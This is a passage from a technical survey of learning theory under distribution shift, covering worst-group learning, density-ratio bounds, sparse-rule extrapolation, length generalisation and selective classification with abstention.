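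Zhang and colleagues' method outputs a randomised predictor, which picks a member of the class at random for each test case. They prove that a learner that must output a single fixed member of the class needs about k·d/ε² examples in the worst case. Noisy labels are also a problem for minimising the worst risk, as they are for DRO. If 30% of the labels in one population are unpredictable, a predictor can meet the goal while getting 30% of cases wrong in every other population.

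Label noise can also remove the reduction in data needed. Hanashiro and colleagues assume that one predictor in the class is the best possible for every population and that 25% of labels disagree with it at random. For a single population, this noise raises the number of examples needed only by a constant factor. But to check whether a predictor's error rate is within one percentage point of the best, the learner has to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 26%, which takes around 10,000 examples in each population. They prove that the only way to avoid needing this many is to learn each population separately.

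The table compares these results for d = 100, k = 50 and ε = 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Order of sample size | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One population, no noise | d/ε | 10,000 |
| 50 populations, no noise | (d + k)/ε | 15,000 |
| 50 populations, 25% noise, shared best predictor | d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε) | 510,000 |
| 50 populations, any labels, randomised predictor | (d + k)/ε² | 1.5 million |
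| 50 populations, any labels, one fixed member of the class | k·d/ε² | 50 million |

In the third row, the learner does no better than the pooled bound with C = 50, which is about 500,000.

### When Q can be any population

A rural clinic's patients may not be a mixture of the patients at large research hospitals. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) studies this case with no assumption about how Q relates to the k observed populations. It assumes only that some predictor f\* in the class has error at most α on each of them.

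No learner can guarantee a low error on an arbitrary Q, so the goal is relative. For a threshold β above α, the strict benchmark is the set of all predictors in the class whose error is at most β on every observed population. The learner's error on Q must be at most ε above that of the worst predictor in this set, for every Q at once. Comparing with the worst member is reasonable because even a learner that knew the k populations exactly would have no evidence for preferring one member of the set to another on an unseen Q.

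Any member of the benchmark meets the goal, so the learner only has to find one. Up to logarithms, and for a fixed confidence level, Dwork and colleagues prove that this takes

β/(β − α)² · k·d

examples in the worst case. For α = 5%, β = 10%, d = 100 and k = 50, that is about 200,000.

Their lower bound uses a class in which each input is a string of bits and each predictor reads one of them. The predictor f\* has an error of α on every population. Every other predictor does equally well on all but one population, where its error is slightly above β, so the benchmark contains only f\*. Each population has its own large block of predictors that fail on it, and only examples from that population can rule them out. Eliminating each block takes about d examples, up to the factor that depends on α and β, and what the learner finds out about one block doesn't help with the next.

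This requires many more samples than multi-distribution learning, where k is only added to d, because doing well on every observed population isn't enough. In the same construction with α = 5% and β = 10%, suppose three predictors that each fail on a different population take a majority vote. Their mistakes are independent, so the vote is wrong on at most 1.4% of cases in every observed population, which is better than f\*. But if Q consists of random strings labelled by f\*, the vote is wrong half the time, because it doesn't depend on the bit that determines f\*'s output. The lower bound holds even for a single Q fixed in advance, so the adversary doesn't need to see the predictor. If the class contains every majority vote of its members and β is more than 2α, such votes belong to the benchmark and the smaller sample bounds apply.

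### Allowing a few failures

The relaxed benchmark also includes predictors that exceed β on up to a fraction γ of the observed populations. If γ is at least 1/k, the sample size becomes

β/(β − α)² · d/γ,

which no longer depends on k. With γ = 10% and the same numbers as before, the learner needs about 40,000 examples, whether there are 50 populations or 1,000. Under the strict benchmark, 1,000 populations would take about 4 million.

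One of Dwork and colleagues' methods repeatedly picks a population at random and draws a small batch of examples from it. It counts how many batches each predictor fails, using a threshold halfway between α and β, and outputs the predictor with the fewest failures. A predictor outside the relaxed benchmark does badly on more than a fraction γ of the populations, so random batches soon detect it, and the learner may never sample from most of the populations.

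The relaxed goal takes less data to meet because it is a weaker guarantee. In the bit-string construction, each predictor fails on only one population, so the relaxed benchmark includes the whole class. The worst predictor in the class is wrong on half of Q, so the learner can meet the goal without looking at any data. The relaxation makes sense if a predictor that works at nearly all hospitals is likely to work at the next one, for instance because a few of the observed hospitals are unusual.

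### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee is vacuous if the observed populations provide little information about Q. In the interval example from the first section, all the training data lie between 0 and 1, and the true interval could run from 2 to 3 or from 4 to 5. If all 50 hospitals have only patients between 0 and 1, both intervals are in the benchmark, so the learner may be wrong on every case when Q lies between 2 and 3, even if more such hospitals are added.

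Adding one informative population would fix this. Suppose the patients of a 51st hospital are spread evenly between 0 and 6, and β = 1%. Any interval left in the benchmark can disagree with the true one over a total length of at most 0.06, so its error is at most 6% if Q is spread evenly between 2 and 3. This is the standard bound again, with C = 6 and a training error of 1%. More generally, if Q is within a density ratio of C of any observed population and follows the same labels, every member of the strict benchmark has an error of at most C·β on Q, even if the learner doesn't know which population that is.

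The relaxed benchmark gives an absolute guarantee if the observed populations are a random sample from a larger collection. Dwork and colleagues show that each member of the benchmark then has an error noticeably above β on at most a fraction γ of the populations in the collection, plus a term that shrinks as k grows. How large k must be depends on the size of the largest set of populations for which the class can do well on any chosen subset and badly on the rest. If that set is large, the learner still has to sample many hospitals, but the total number of labelled patients it needs is only of order d for fixed γ, α and β.

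## Which assumptions about the true function help when the density ratio is bounded?

The most useful assumptions let the learner use a label at one input to predict the labels at others. Smoothness allows this only for nearby inputs, so the learner may need an enormous sample when the inputs have many features. If the true function is linear, every label helps predict the labels at all other inputs, and a density ratio of 1,000 may only double the error.

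### Smooth labels and nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each test input the label of the closest training input. Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner (2012), in *Domain adaptation – can quantity compensate for quality?*, prove that a larger sample from P can replace a sample from Q for this rule. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, list the assumptions: covariate shift, a bound on how much more likely certain sets are under Q than under P, and Lipschitz labels, meaning labels can't change too quickly from one input to the next.

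A simple case shows why this works. Suppose the inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, the labels have no noise, and any two inputs with different labels are at least γ apart.

1. Cut the cube into N boxes, each with a diagonal shorter than γ. All inputs in a box then have the same label.
2. If a box contains a training example, every test input in that box has a training example less than γ away, so the rule labels it correctly. Mistakes happen only in boxes without training examples.
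3. A box with probability p under P has no training examples with probability (1 − p)^n. On average, it therefore adds p·(1 − p)^n to the total probability of the empty boxes, which is never more than 1/(e·n).
4. The empty boxes together have an expected probability of at most N/(e·n) under P, so the expected error is at most C·N/(e·n) under the worst Q. This includes a Q that the adversary chooses after seeing the sample.

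When C = 10, γ = 0.1 and the target error is 1%, ten boxes are enough for one feature, and the bound requires 3,679 examples. With ten features, each side of the cube must be cut into 32 parts, which makes about 10^15 boxes, and the bound requires about 4 × 10^17 examples. Even with γ = 0.5, it requires about 100 billion examples for ten features.

No other method can avoid this exponential growth. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 11 points along each side, or about 26 billion points with ten features, and smoothness allows any labelling of them. The VC dimension is therefore at least 26 billion, and the earlier lower bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to it. Real data can be much easier, because boxes with no probability under P don't count. If ten measurements all depend on one underlying quantity, the inputs lie along a curve and pass through few boxes.

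When the true function is smooth, the learner can also assume less about Q. The proof applies the cap only to whole boxes, so Q can differ from P in any way inside a box. In the earlier example with odd and even multiples of a tiny number, C is infinite for single points but close to 1 for boxes.

Noisy labels cause a different problem, because the rule copies the noise. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the copied label disagrees with the test label 18% of the time, even when the neighbour is very close. Averaging the labels of several neighbours reduces this disagreement. Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner also show that their assumptions aren't always enough when the learner must pick its classifier from a fixed class, since the best classifier in that class for P may not be the best for Q.

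### A finer measure of how well P covers Q

For numerical labels, the learner can predict at x by averaging the labels of all training examples within a distance h. About n·P(B(x,h)) examples are that close, where B(x,h) is the ball of radius h around x. If the label noise has variance σ², the noise in the average has variance of about σ²/(n·P(B(x,h))). Averaging this over test inputs gives σ²·ρ_h/n, where

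ρ_h = the average of 1/P(B(x,h)) over x drawn from Q.

Ma and colleagues proposed this measure in a separate paper as a finer alternative to earlier measures of how P and Q differ. *Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (2023) applies it to training data that arrive in sequence and depend on one another.

Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, and Q is uniform on the last thousandth of that interval, so C = 1,000. With h = 0.05, ρ_h is about 20, compared with about 10 when Q = P. The shift only doubles the noise, because the test inputs have plenty of training examples nearby.

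Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, points out that measures of this kind become infinite when the inputs have no upper or lower limit, and instead considers the exponents γ for which the average of p(x)^(−γ) under Q is finite, where p is the density of P. For one feature and a Lipschitz function, the error falls roughly as n^(−2/3) if the average is finite for some γ above 2/3, and otherwise roughly as n^(−γ) for the largest γ at which it is finite.

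For example, suppose the inputs are waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 under P. If the mean rises to 1.25 under Q, the density ratio is unbounded, but the average is finite for γ below 0.8 and the rate is the same as without shift. If the mean rises to 2, the average is finite only for γ below 1/2. The error then falls roughly as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about four times as much data, compared with 2.8 times without shift. If the density ratio is capped at C, the shift can raise the average by at most a factor of C, so it never worsens the rate in this bound. Zamolodtchikov's method is a nearest-neighbour average that adapts to how dense the training data are around each input. The learner must know how smooth the function is, but nothing about Q. His theory excludes some common distributions, including the normal.

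*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) finds that a learner can often ignore the shift even when the ratio is unbounded, provided that large ratios are rare enough. In one of its examples, P is again exponential with mean 1 and the ratio at x is x itself. The ratio exceeds 23 for only about two or three test cases in a billion, so if the loss is at most 1, the risk under Q is at most 23 times the risk under P, plus a few billionths. In the paper's simulations, the unweighted method sometimes did better than importance weighting with the true ratio.

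### Why the kernel penalty must depend on C

Theorems by Ma and colleagues explain why kernel ridge regression copes with a cap of C better than ERM does.

Kernel methods write a function as a weighted sum of features, with weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on. In the case considered here, the complexity of a function is the sum of j²·θⱼ², so later features cost more. ERM minimises the training loss over all functions with complexity at most 1. Ridge regression has no such limit and instead adds λ times the complexity to the loss. If the true function has complexity 1, Ma and colleagues bound the error of ridge regression under Q by

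4λC + 80σ²·C·(log n/n)·Σ 1/(1 + λC·j²).

The first term is the error from shrinking the weights too much, and the second is the error from fitting noise. A feature that varies in only 1/C of the training cases has little effect on the training loss, so the penalty shrinks its weight too easily. The best λ is therefore proportional to C^(−1/3), so with a cap of 1,000 it is a tenth of the usual penalty. With a fixed number of features, as in linear regression, the recommended λ doesn't depend on C.

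The example they use to show that ERM can fail has as many features as training cases. Under Q, every feature is plus or minus one at random. Under P the same is true, except that the first feature is zero in all but 1/C of cases. The true function is simply the first feature, so its weight of 1 uses up the entire complexity budget. With n = 100,000, C = 1,000 and noise of variance 1, an approximate calculation gives:

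| | ERM | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the rare feature (true value 1) | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Complexity of the fitted function (true value 1) | 1 | 7 |
| Error under P | 0.00045 | 0.00073 |
| Error under Q | 0.13 | 0.02 |

ERM can fit noise with the other features only if it reduces the weight on the rare one. Reducing that weight from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.00001 to the error under P, but it frees enough of the budget to lower the training loss by about 0.0007. The same reduction adds 0.01 to the error under Q. Ridge regression can fit noise without reducing the rare feature's weight as much, because its complexity can exceed 1. It therefore fits more noise than ERM, which makes its error under P higher.

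Ma and colleagues prove that the error of ERM is at least of order C³/n² in this example, while the best achievable error is of order (C/n)^(2/3). ERM's error is therefore larger than the best achievable once C exceeds about n^(4/7), or roughly 720 for 100,000 examples if we ignore constants. This may happen at a smaller C, since C³/n² is only a lower bound.

### When the function has a known form

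Suppose the true function is a straight line, P is uniform between 0 and 1, and the labels have noise of variance σ². After fitting a line to n examples by least squares, the expected squared error at x is about

(σ²/n)·(1 + 12·(x − 1/2)²).

This averages 2σ²/n under P and reaches 4σ²/n at the two ends. An adversary who fixes Q in advance can therefore at most double the expected error, however large C is.

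Importance weighting would do much worse here. If Q is uniform on the last thousandth of the interval, the weights are zero for all but about one in a thousand training examples. The expected error is then about 2,000σ²/n, 500 times as large as without weighting.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this result. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, and for a line with normal noise it is the same as least squares. The theorem uses the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely one example, on average, determines each parameter. Call it I_P for examples from P and I_Q for examples from Q. For a well-specified model with d parameters and a large enough sample, the expected loss under Q exceeds the lowest possible by at most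 a constant times

Tr(I_Q·I_P⁻¹)·log(d/δ)/n,

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_P⁻¹ describes how uncertain the parameters are after training, and I_Q describes how much an error in each parameter matters on the test distribution. For the line, the trace is 2 when Q = P and about 4 when Q is at either end.

Under a density ratio cap of C, the trace is at most C·d, so the shift increases the data needed by at most the usual factor of C. The increase is exactly C in the earlier example where all but 1/C of the training inputs are sequences of zeros. The theorem also holds without a cap. For example, if the inputs are normal with variance 1 and their mean moves from 0 to 1, the trace for a linear model with a single weight rises from 1 to 2. For the same shift, the earlier bound for arbitrary classes required about 23 times as much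 data at a target error of 1%.

Ge and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor, even when both P and Q are known. Knowing Q doesn't help much because the same parameters are best under every distribution of inputs. Feng and Tian's slides on covariate shift, *Lecture 3* (2024), split the argument into two steps. First, the training data determine the parameters accurately, and second, accurate parameters give accurate predictions on Q. The first step requires the training inputs to vary enough.

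This doesn't contradict the failure of ERM in the kernel example, where the number of features grew with the sample and ERM had to trade one weight against the others to stay within the budget. Ge and colleagues fix the number of parameters, let the sample grow and impose no budget.

The required sample size is less clear. In a logistic regression example with ten parameters and a shift of length 3, the trace is of order 19, but the guarantee holds only once there are several million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ge and colleagues say this threshold may not be tight.

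The guarantee also depends on the model being correctly specified. They show that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters when the model is misspecified, much as ERM picks the bad predictor in the earlier two-predictor example.

### Accuracy at every input

If a predictor is within r of the true function at every possible input, its risk is at most r² under every Q on those inputs. This property, called sup-norm accuracy, protects against an adaptive adversary even with no cap on the density ratio. But the learner can't achieve it without assuming some structure in the true function, because otherwise an input missing from the sample could have any label.

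Suppose the true function is constant on each of 100 equally likely regions, and the learner averages about 1,000 labels in each region, where the label noise has variance 1. The expected squared error is about 0.001 in every region, but by chance some averages are much less accurate than others.

| Adversary | Expected risk under Q | C times the risk under P |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, C = 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
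| Adaptive, C = 10 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Adaptive, C = 100 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| Adaptive, no cap | 0.008 | no bound |

With C = 100, the adversary can already put all its weight on the region with the largest error, so raising C further makes no difference. For the straight line, the expected largest squared error is at most 8σ²/n, because the gap between two lines is widest at one end of the interval.

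For richer classes, sup-norm accuracy takes more data. A function between 0 and 1 whose squared slope averages at most 1 can have a bump of height r as narrow as about r², so only about n·r² of the n training examples fall on it. With noise of variance 1, the learner can't reliably detect the bump until n·r⁴ is around 1. So the largest squared error can't shrink faster than about n^(−1/2), while the average squared error can fall as n^(−2/3). With a million examples, these rates give about 0.001 and 0.0001.

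With a cap of C, the best rate for a Q fixed in advance is about (C/n)^(2/3). For a million examples, this is below 0.001 until C reaches about 32. Aiming for accuracy everywhere therefore gives a weaker guarantee than necessary for mild shifts, but can give a better one for severe shifts. Accuracy everywhere also requires P to put enough probability near every input, which a density ratio cap doesn't ensure. Under the cap, errors where P is very small do little harm, because Q can't put much weight there either.

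### How far one label reaches

Suppose again that P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is confined to the last thousandth of that interval. Out of 100,000 training examples, about 100 fall in that last thousandth. If the true function can be anything, only the labels at exactly the tested inputs help. If it barely changes over a distance of 0.05, about 5,000 examples are close enough to use, and if it is a straight line, all 100,000 help. Both assumptions make up for the lack of test data by letting the learner apply what it learns in regions that are common in training to rare ones.

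Relying on distant examples is also risky. If the function bends sharply in the last thousandth, the learner can't detect the bend from the other 99,900 examples, and a line fitted to all the data will mostly follow them. The learner can check the 100 examples inside the region for a bend, but that is a small sample, and without data from Q it doesn't know which region to check.

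## What can be guaranteed where the training data never reached?

Without a density ratio bound, the test distribution Q may put all its probability on inputs that had zero probability in training. A learner can guarantee low error on those inputs only if its assumptions about the true function let the training labels determine their labels. Otherwise, it can still avoid mistakes by declining to answer.

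### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose each input has two binary features, x1 and x2, and x2 is always 0 in training. The rule "output x1" gives the same training labels as the rule "output x1 XOR x2", which flips x1 whenever x2 is 1. If x2 is always 1 under the test distribution Q, the two rules disagree on every test case, so a learner that predicts well if one rule is true will predict badly if the other is.

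Aaronson and colleagues describe a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos that all have a red top-left pixel. The data also fit a network that swaps the two labels when that pixel is yellow. They compare this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green".

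Smooth functions have the same problem. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) compare the sine function with a polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two differ by at most 0.007, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Let Δ be the root-mean-square difference between the two functions under P, and σ the standard deviation of the label noise. Aguilar and colleagues prove that any test that uses n training examples to decide which function produced the labels is right with probability at most Φ(√n·Δ/(2σ)) for at least one of the two functions, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For evenly spread inputs and σ = 0.1, the bound is 59% with 1,000 examples, and reaching 99% takes more than 100,000. The same bound applies to checking predictions on held-out data from P.

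Without noise, the data do distinguish the two functions, but a learner may still extrapolate badly. Aguilar and colleagues trained a neural network on noiseless values of the sine between −π and π. Between π and 3π, its average error was 156% of the sine's average size. When they gave an identical network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error was 0.3%. Both networks fitted the training range equally well. The second extrapolated accurately because its inputs built in the assumption that the function repeats.

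### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues assume that the true rule uses few features. They call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules available on any fixed set of k features. If the true rule f is k-sparse, then up to a constant factor a sample of

((d + k·log n)/ε)·log(1/(δ·ε))

examples is enough for the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h in the class that fits the whole sample has an error of at most ε under every Q that matches P on the features used by f or h. To match, Q must give these features the same joint distribution as P does. It can do anything to the other features, so P and Q need not have a single input in common.

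The proof is short:

1. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. Q and P match on those features, so the probability of disagreement is the same under both.
2. It is therefore enough for h to have a low error under P. The class of all k-sparse rules combines at most n^k smaller classes, one for each choice of features, and its VC dimension is at most 4d + 10k·ln n. The standard theorem for a single distribution does the rest.

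The learner doesn't need to be given the relevant features, and searching for them takes few extra examples. Going from 1,000 features to a million only doubles the k·log n term. The match can also be approximate. If the ε-weight ratio on the relevant features is at least r, the learner needs about 1/r times as many examples.

A learner can fail even when Q matches P on the features that the true rule uses. If f is x1, k is 2, and x2 is always 0 in training, then x1 XOR x2 is also in the class and fits the sample. If x2 is always 1 in testing, this rule is wrong on every test case, even though the distribution of x1 hasn't changed.

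Setting k = 1 excludes the XOR rule but still allows shortcuts. Suppose a third feature, x3, always equals x1 in training, and each is 1 half the time. The rule "output x3" uses one feature and fits the sample perfectly. If each feature keeps the same distribution under Q but the two become independent, this rule is wrong half the time. A model that recognises a scanner instead of a disease fails in the same way when the scanner no longer predicts the disease.

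So which test distributions are safe depends on the rule the learner picks. The guarantee holds against an adversary who leaves the features of both f and h alone, even if the adversary chooses Q after seeing h. But if the adversary only has to leave the features of f alone, it can change any extra features that h uses.

### When the simplest rule is wrong

A preference for sparse rules helps only if the true rule is sparse. If the true rule is x1 XOR x2 and x2 was always 0 in training, a learner that prefers fewer features will choose x1 and be wrong whenever x2 is 1. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves a general version for learners that choose the lowest-degree function that fits the data. That function uses only coordinates that varied in training, so it can't equal a true function that depends on others. This is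 consistent with the sparsity theorem, which gives no guarantee when Q changes a feature that the true rule uses.

How sparse a rule is also depends on the features used to describe the inputs. Goodman imagined people whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until the date, then green). To them, "green" would be the complicated idea, since they would have to define it as grue until the date and bleen afterwards. Aaronson and colleagues assume that the world comes with distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels, rather than trying to derive the right features from the data.

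Letting a rule depend on k weighted sums of the features, instead of k of the original features, relaxes this assumption. Such a rule has the form g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows, so rotating the features no longer matters. The guarantee is the same, except that Q must now match P on the subspace spanned by the rows of both rules' matrices.

Allowing any subspace takes far more data. For rules that output 1 when three linear conditions hold, with n = 1,000, Aaronson and colleagues bound the VC dimension at about 500 if the conditions involve two of the original features. The bound rises to about 25,000 if the conditions can involve any two-dimensional subspace. This second bound grows in proportion to n, which is unavoidable even for a single linear condition.

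The function g also has to be reasonably simple. Suppose g outputs 1 when the whole-number part of its input is odd and 0 otherwise. The rules g(w·x), with w any vector of length 1, then have infinite VC dimension even though g is fixed. If points lie at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along a line from the origin, their labels are successive binary digits of the cosine of the angle between w and the line. Every labelling of the points can therefore be produced by choosing a suitable w, and no sample size is large enough for the theorem.

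### What the learner can't check

A learner can identify which features its own rule uses, but not necessarily which ones the true rule uses. Without data from Q, it also can't detect whether any of the true rule's features have changed.

Aaronson and colleagues trained models to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them in Texas. A penalty on the size of the weights controlled how many of the 711 available columns each model used. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts high and low earners equally.

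| Columns used | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Going from 102 columns to 702 barely changed the score in California but lowered it by nearly ten points in Texas. A learner with only Californian data would have had no reason to prefer the smaller model except a general belief in sparsity. The larger models used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. Some columns stood for categories recorded only in California, so they were zero for every Texan. Aaronson and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't test the theorem's condition, because they compared the columns one at a time and don't know which ones the true rule uses.

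If no sparse rule is perfect, the guarantee includes another unknown, λ, which is the lowest sum of training and test error that any one rule achieves. When P and Q match on the relevant features, the error of ERM under Q is at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class. Estimating λ requires labels from Q.

Other routes to extrapolation also need information about Q. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their exact values in one region determine them elsewhere. It derives error rates well outside the training range, but its methods need an estimate of the region where the test inputs lie. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) considers learners that first convert each input into a simpler representation. It proves that the conversion can guarantee the best possible predictions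 on every test distribution only if it keeps the information that predicts the label and maps training and test inputs to the same set of values. A learner that knows nothing about Q can't ensure this. Its representation may beat one that maps all inputs to the same value on some test distributions outside the training data, but for each of these there are many where it does worse.

### How much depends on which inputs come first

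*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what a learner could do with perfect data from part of the input space. The set of possible inputs is countably infinite, and a sequence of growing finite regions, called a hierarchy, eventually covers all of it. At each level, the learner gets the correct label of every input in that level's region. The question is how many levels it needs to identify the true function exactly, including on inputs for which it has no labels.

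The answer depends on what the number of levels is allowed to vary with. For yes-or-no labels and a class of at least three functions, the results are:

| The number of levels may depend on | Achievable when |
|---|---|
| The hierarchy and the true function | The class is countable |
| The hierarchy only | The class is finite |
| The true function only | Never |
| Neither | Never |

A class is countable if its functions can be put in a list, as all computer programs can. The learner for the first row outputs the first function on the list that fits every label so far. Each wrong function ahead of the true one eventually conflicts with a label, so the learner ends up with the true function and keeps it.

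However, the labels may never confirm that the learner has succeeded. Suppose the class contains the function that is 0 everywhere and, for each input, a function that is 1 at that input only. If the all-zero function is the correct one and comes first on the list, the learner is right from the start, but infinitely many other functions still fit after any finite number of labels.

Any two functions in a finite class differ on some input, so there is a level at which the learner has seen such an input for every pair. At that level, the learner can identify the true function, whichever one it is. No single level is enough for an infinite class, because N labelled inputs can distinguish at most 2^N functions.

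The last two rows follow from an argument about any three functions in the class. There are only two labels, so at least two of the functions agree on each input. With infinitely many inputs, some pair must agree on infinitely many of them. An adversary who controls the hierarchy can reveal as many of these inputs as it likes before any others. While it does so, the learner can't tell the two functions apart.

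Yang and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for any class of three or more functions. For any number M, there is a hierarchy in which every learner fails to identify some function in the class by level M. The adversary can choose this hierarchy without knowing the learning algorithm. Restricting the class avoids classical no-free-lunch theorems, which require it to contain every possible labelling, but this theorem applies even to a class of three functions.

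Accepting a small error doesn't remove the dependence on the hierarchy either. For a fixed hierarchy and Q, a learner that reproduces the labels it has seen can only be wrong outside the observed region, and the probability of landing there under Q shrinks to zero. But if Q gives every input some probability, there is an error threshold that no learner can guarantee to meet for all hierarchies within any fixed number of levels.

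Yang and colleagues then return to random training samples and prove a result in each direction:

- **P gives every input some probability.** For a finite class, one sample size is enough whatever the true function is. With high probability, the sample contains an input on which each pair of functions differs, so the learner identifies the true function and makes no errors on any Q. The sample may have to be huge. With ten functions and a pair that differs only on a one-in-a-million input, the bound asks for about 9 million examples for 99% confidence.
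- **P misses some inputs.** For any class of three or more functions and any Q that gives every input some probability, there is a P under which learning fails. P can even cover infinitely many inputs, as long as two of the functions agree on all of them. For every learner and sample size, some true function leaves the error above a fixed level with probability at least one half.

### Length generalisation

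Models that learn to add five-digit numbers often fail on six-digit ones. In this setting, inputs form a hierarchy ordered by length, and the model trains on short inputs and is tested on longer ones. For some classes of functions, theorists have worked out how long the training inputs must be to guarantee generalization to longer ones.

Yang and colleagues' simplest case is finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. If an automaton has at most q states, the labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine how it labels every string. For ten states, that means all strings of up to 18 symbols.

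More powerful classes may have no usable bound. If an algorithm could compute a sufficient training length from the size of a program, it could also decide whether two programs always give the same answer, by comparing them on every string up to that length. For some programming languages no algorithm can decide this, so those languages have no computable bound. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves this for C-RASP, a small language that theorists use to model what transformers, the networks behind language models, can compute. For a restricted version of C-RASP, a length that grows exponentially with program size is enough.

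Later results make these bounds somewhat more useful. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the length from exponential to polynomial by measuring strings after compression, although the number of training examples still grows exponentially with program size. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives bounds for transformers with many layers if they calculate with a fixed number of digits.

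All these bounds assume that the data arrive in order of length. Suppose instead that the learner sees all-0 strings first. An automaton that always outputs 0 and one that outputs 1 if the string contains a 1 agree on every such string, so no number of these strings can distinguish them, even though each automaton needs at most two states. Yang and colleagues make the same point about transformers. A bound for longer inputs doesn't apply to deeper recursion or harder theorems, even for the same model.

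### Predicting only where every consistent rule agrees

A learner can avoid guessing if it is allowed to abstain. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses a method in which the learner keeps every function in its class that fits the whole training sample. It labels a new input if all of these functions agree on the label, and otherwise abstains.

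If the class is well-specified and the labels have no noise, the true function is among the remaining functions, so every prediction is correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no method with the same guarantee can answer on more inputs, because when two remaining functions disagree on an input, either could be true and any answer might be wrong.

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to distribution shift. Its predictions are correct under every Q, even one that shares no inputs with P, because the argument for their correctness doesn't depend on the distribution. The adversary can only make the learner abstain more often. If the density ratio between Q and P is at most C, the abstention rate under Q is at most C times the rate under P, because the same bound holds for the probability of any event. Without a bound on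 the ratio, the abstention rate can reach 100%.

For example, a cut-off rule on a line outputs 1 to the left of the cut-off and 0 to the right. The learner abstains only between the last training input with label 1 and the first with label 0. If P is uniform between 0 and 1, this gap contains about 0.2% of the probability on average with 1,000 examples, so with C = 10 the average abstention rate is at most about 2%. With no cap, the adversary can put all of Q inside the gap, even if it must choose Q in advance, because the gap always surrounds the true cut-off.

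But if Q lies entirely between 2 and 3, the learner always answers and is always right once the sample contains an input labelled 0, because every cut-off that fits the sample then gives label 0 to all inputs in that range. This holds even though C is infinite.

Balcan and colleagues measure this difference with a disagreement coefficient, Θ. For each r, the disagreement region contains the inputs on which at least two functions disagree, among the functions in the class that differ from the true one with probability at most r under P. Θ is the largest ratio of this region's Q-probability to r, over all r above ε. With a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², the average abstention rate under Q is at most Θ·ε + δ. For a true cut-off in the middle of the interval, Θ is 2 when Q = P and at most 2C under a cap. If all of Q lies within ε of the cut-off, Θ is 1/ε and the bound is vacuous. If Q lies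 between 2 and 3, Θ is only 2, because any cut-off that mislabels one of these inputs also mislabels half of the training distribution.

### The cost of certainty

A learner that must never be wrong needs more data than one that may occasionally be wrong. For a finite class of N functions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the abstention rate under P is at most (N·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n with probability 1 − δ. This bound grows linearly with N, while the error bound for ERM grows only with ln N. With 1,000 functions, 100,000 examples, 99% confidence and C = 10, the learner may abstain on up to 7% of test cases, while ERM answers every case and errs on at most 0.12%. The dependence on N is unavoidable in general. For example, if each function is 1 at a different single input and 0 elsewhere, an example with label 0 rules out at most one function.

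For infinite classes, the learner may have to abstain on almost everything, even with no shift. Suppose the class is intervals on a line and all the training labels are 0. Any input outside the sample could lie in a tiny interval labelled 1 that contains no training points, so the learner abstains on all such inputs. ERM could predict 0 everywhere and would probably have a very low error under P. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this can also happen with linear classifiers in two dimensions. In their example, the two labels lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and a straight line can separate any unseen point from the rest of its arc. For some other distributions, such as a mixture of several normal distributions, they prove that the abstention rate falls towards zero as the sample grows.

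The learner can decide whether to abstain without listing all the functions that fit the training data. For linear classifiers, it can add the new input to that data with label 0, check whether a line still separates the two labels, and repeat the check with label 1. It abstains if both checks succeed. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently for neural networks.

The certainty also depends on the class containing the true rule. Suppose the true rule is x1 XOR x2, x2 was always 0 in training, and the class contains only rules that use one feature. If x1 is the only rule in the class that fits the training data, no other rule can disagree with it, so the learner never abstains and is wrong whenever x2 is 1. Adding two-feature rules to the class prevents these errors by making the learner abstain whenever x2 is 1. But it would also abstain there if the true rule were x1,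 even though the learner with the smaller class would then have been right every time.

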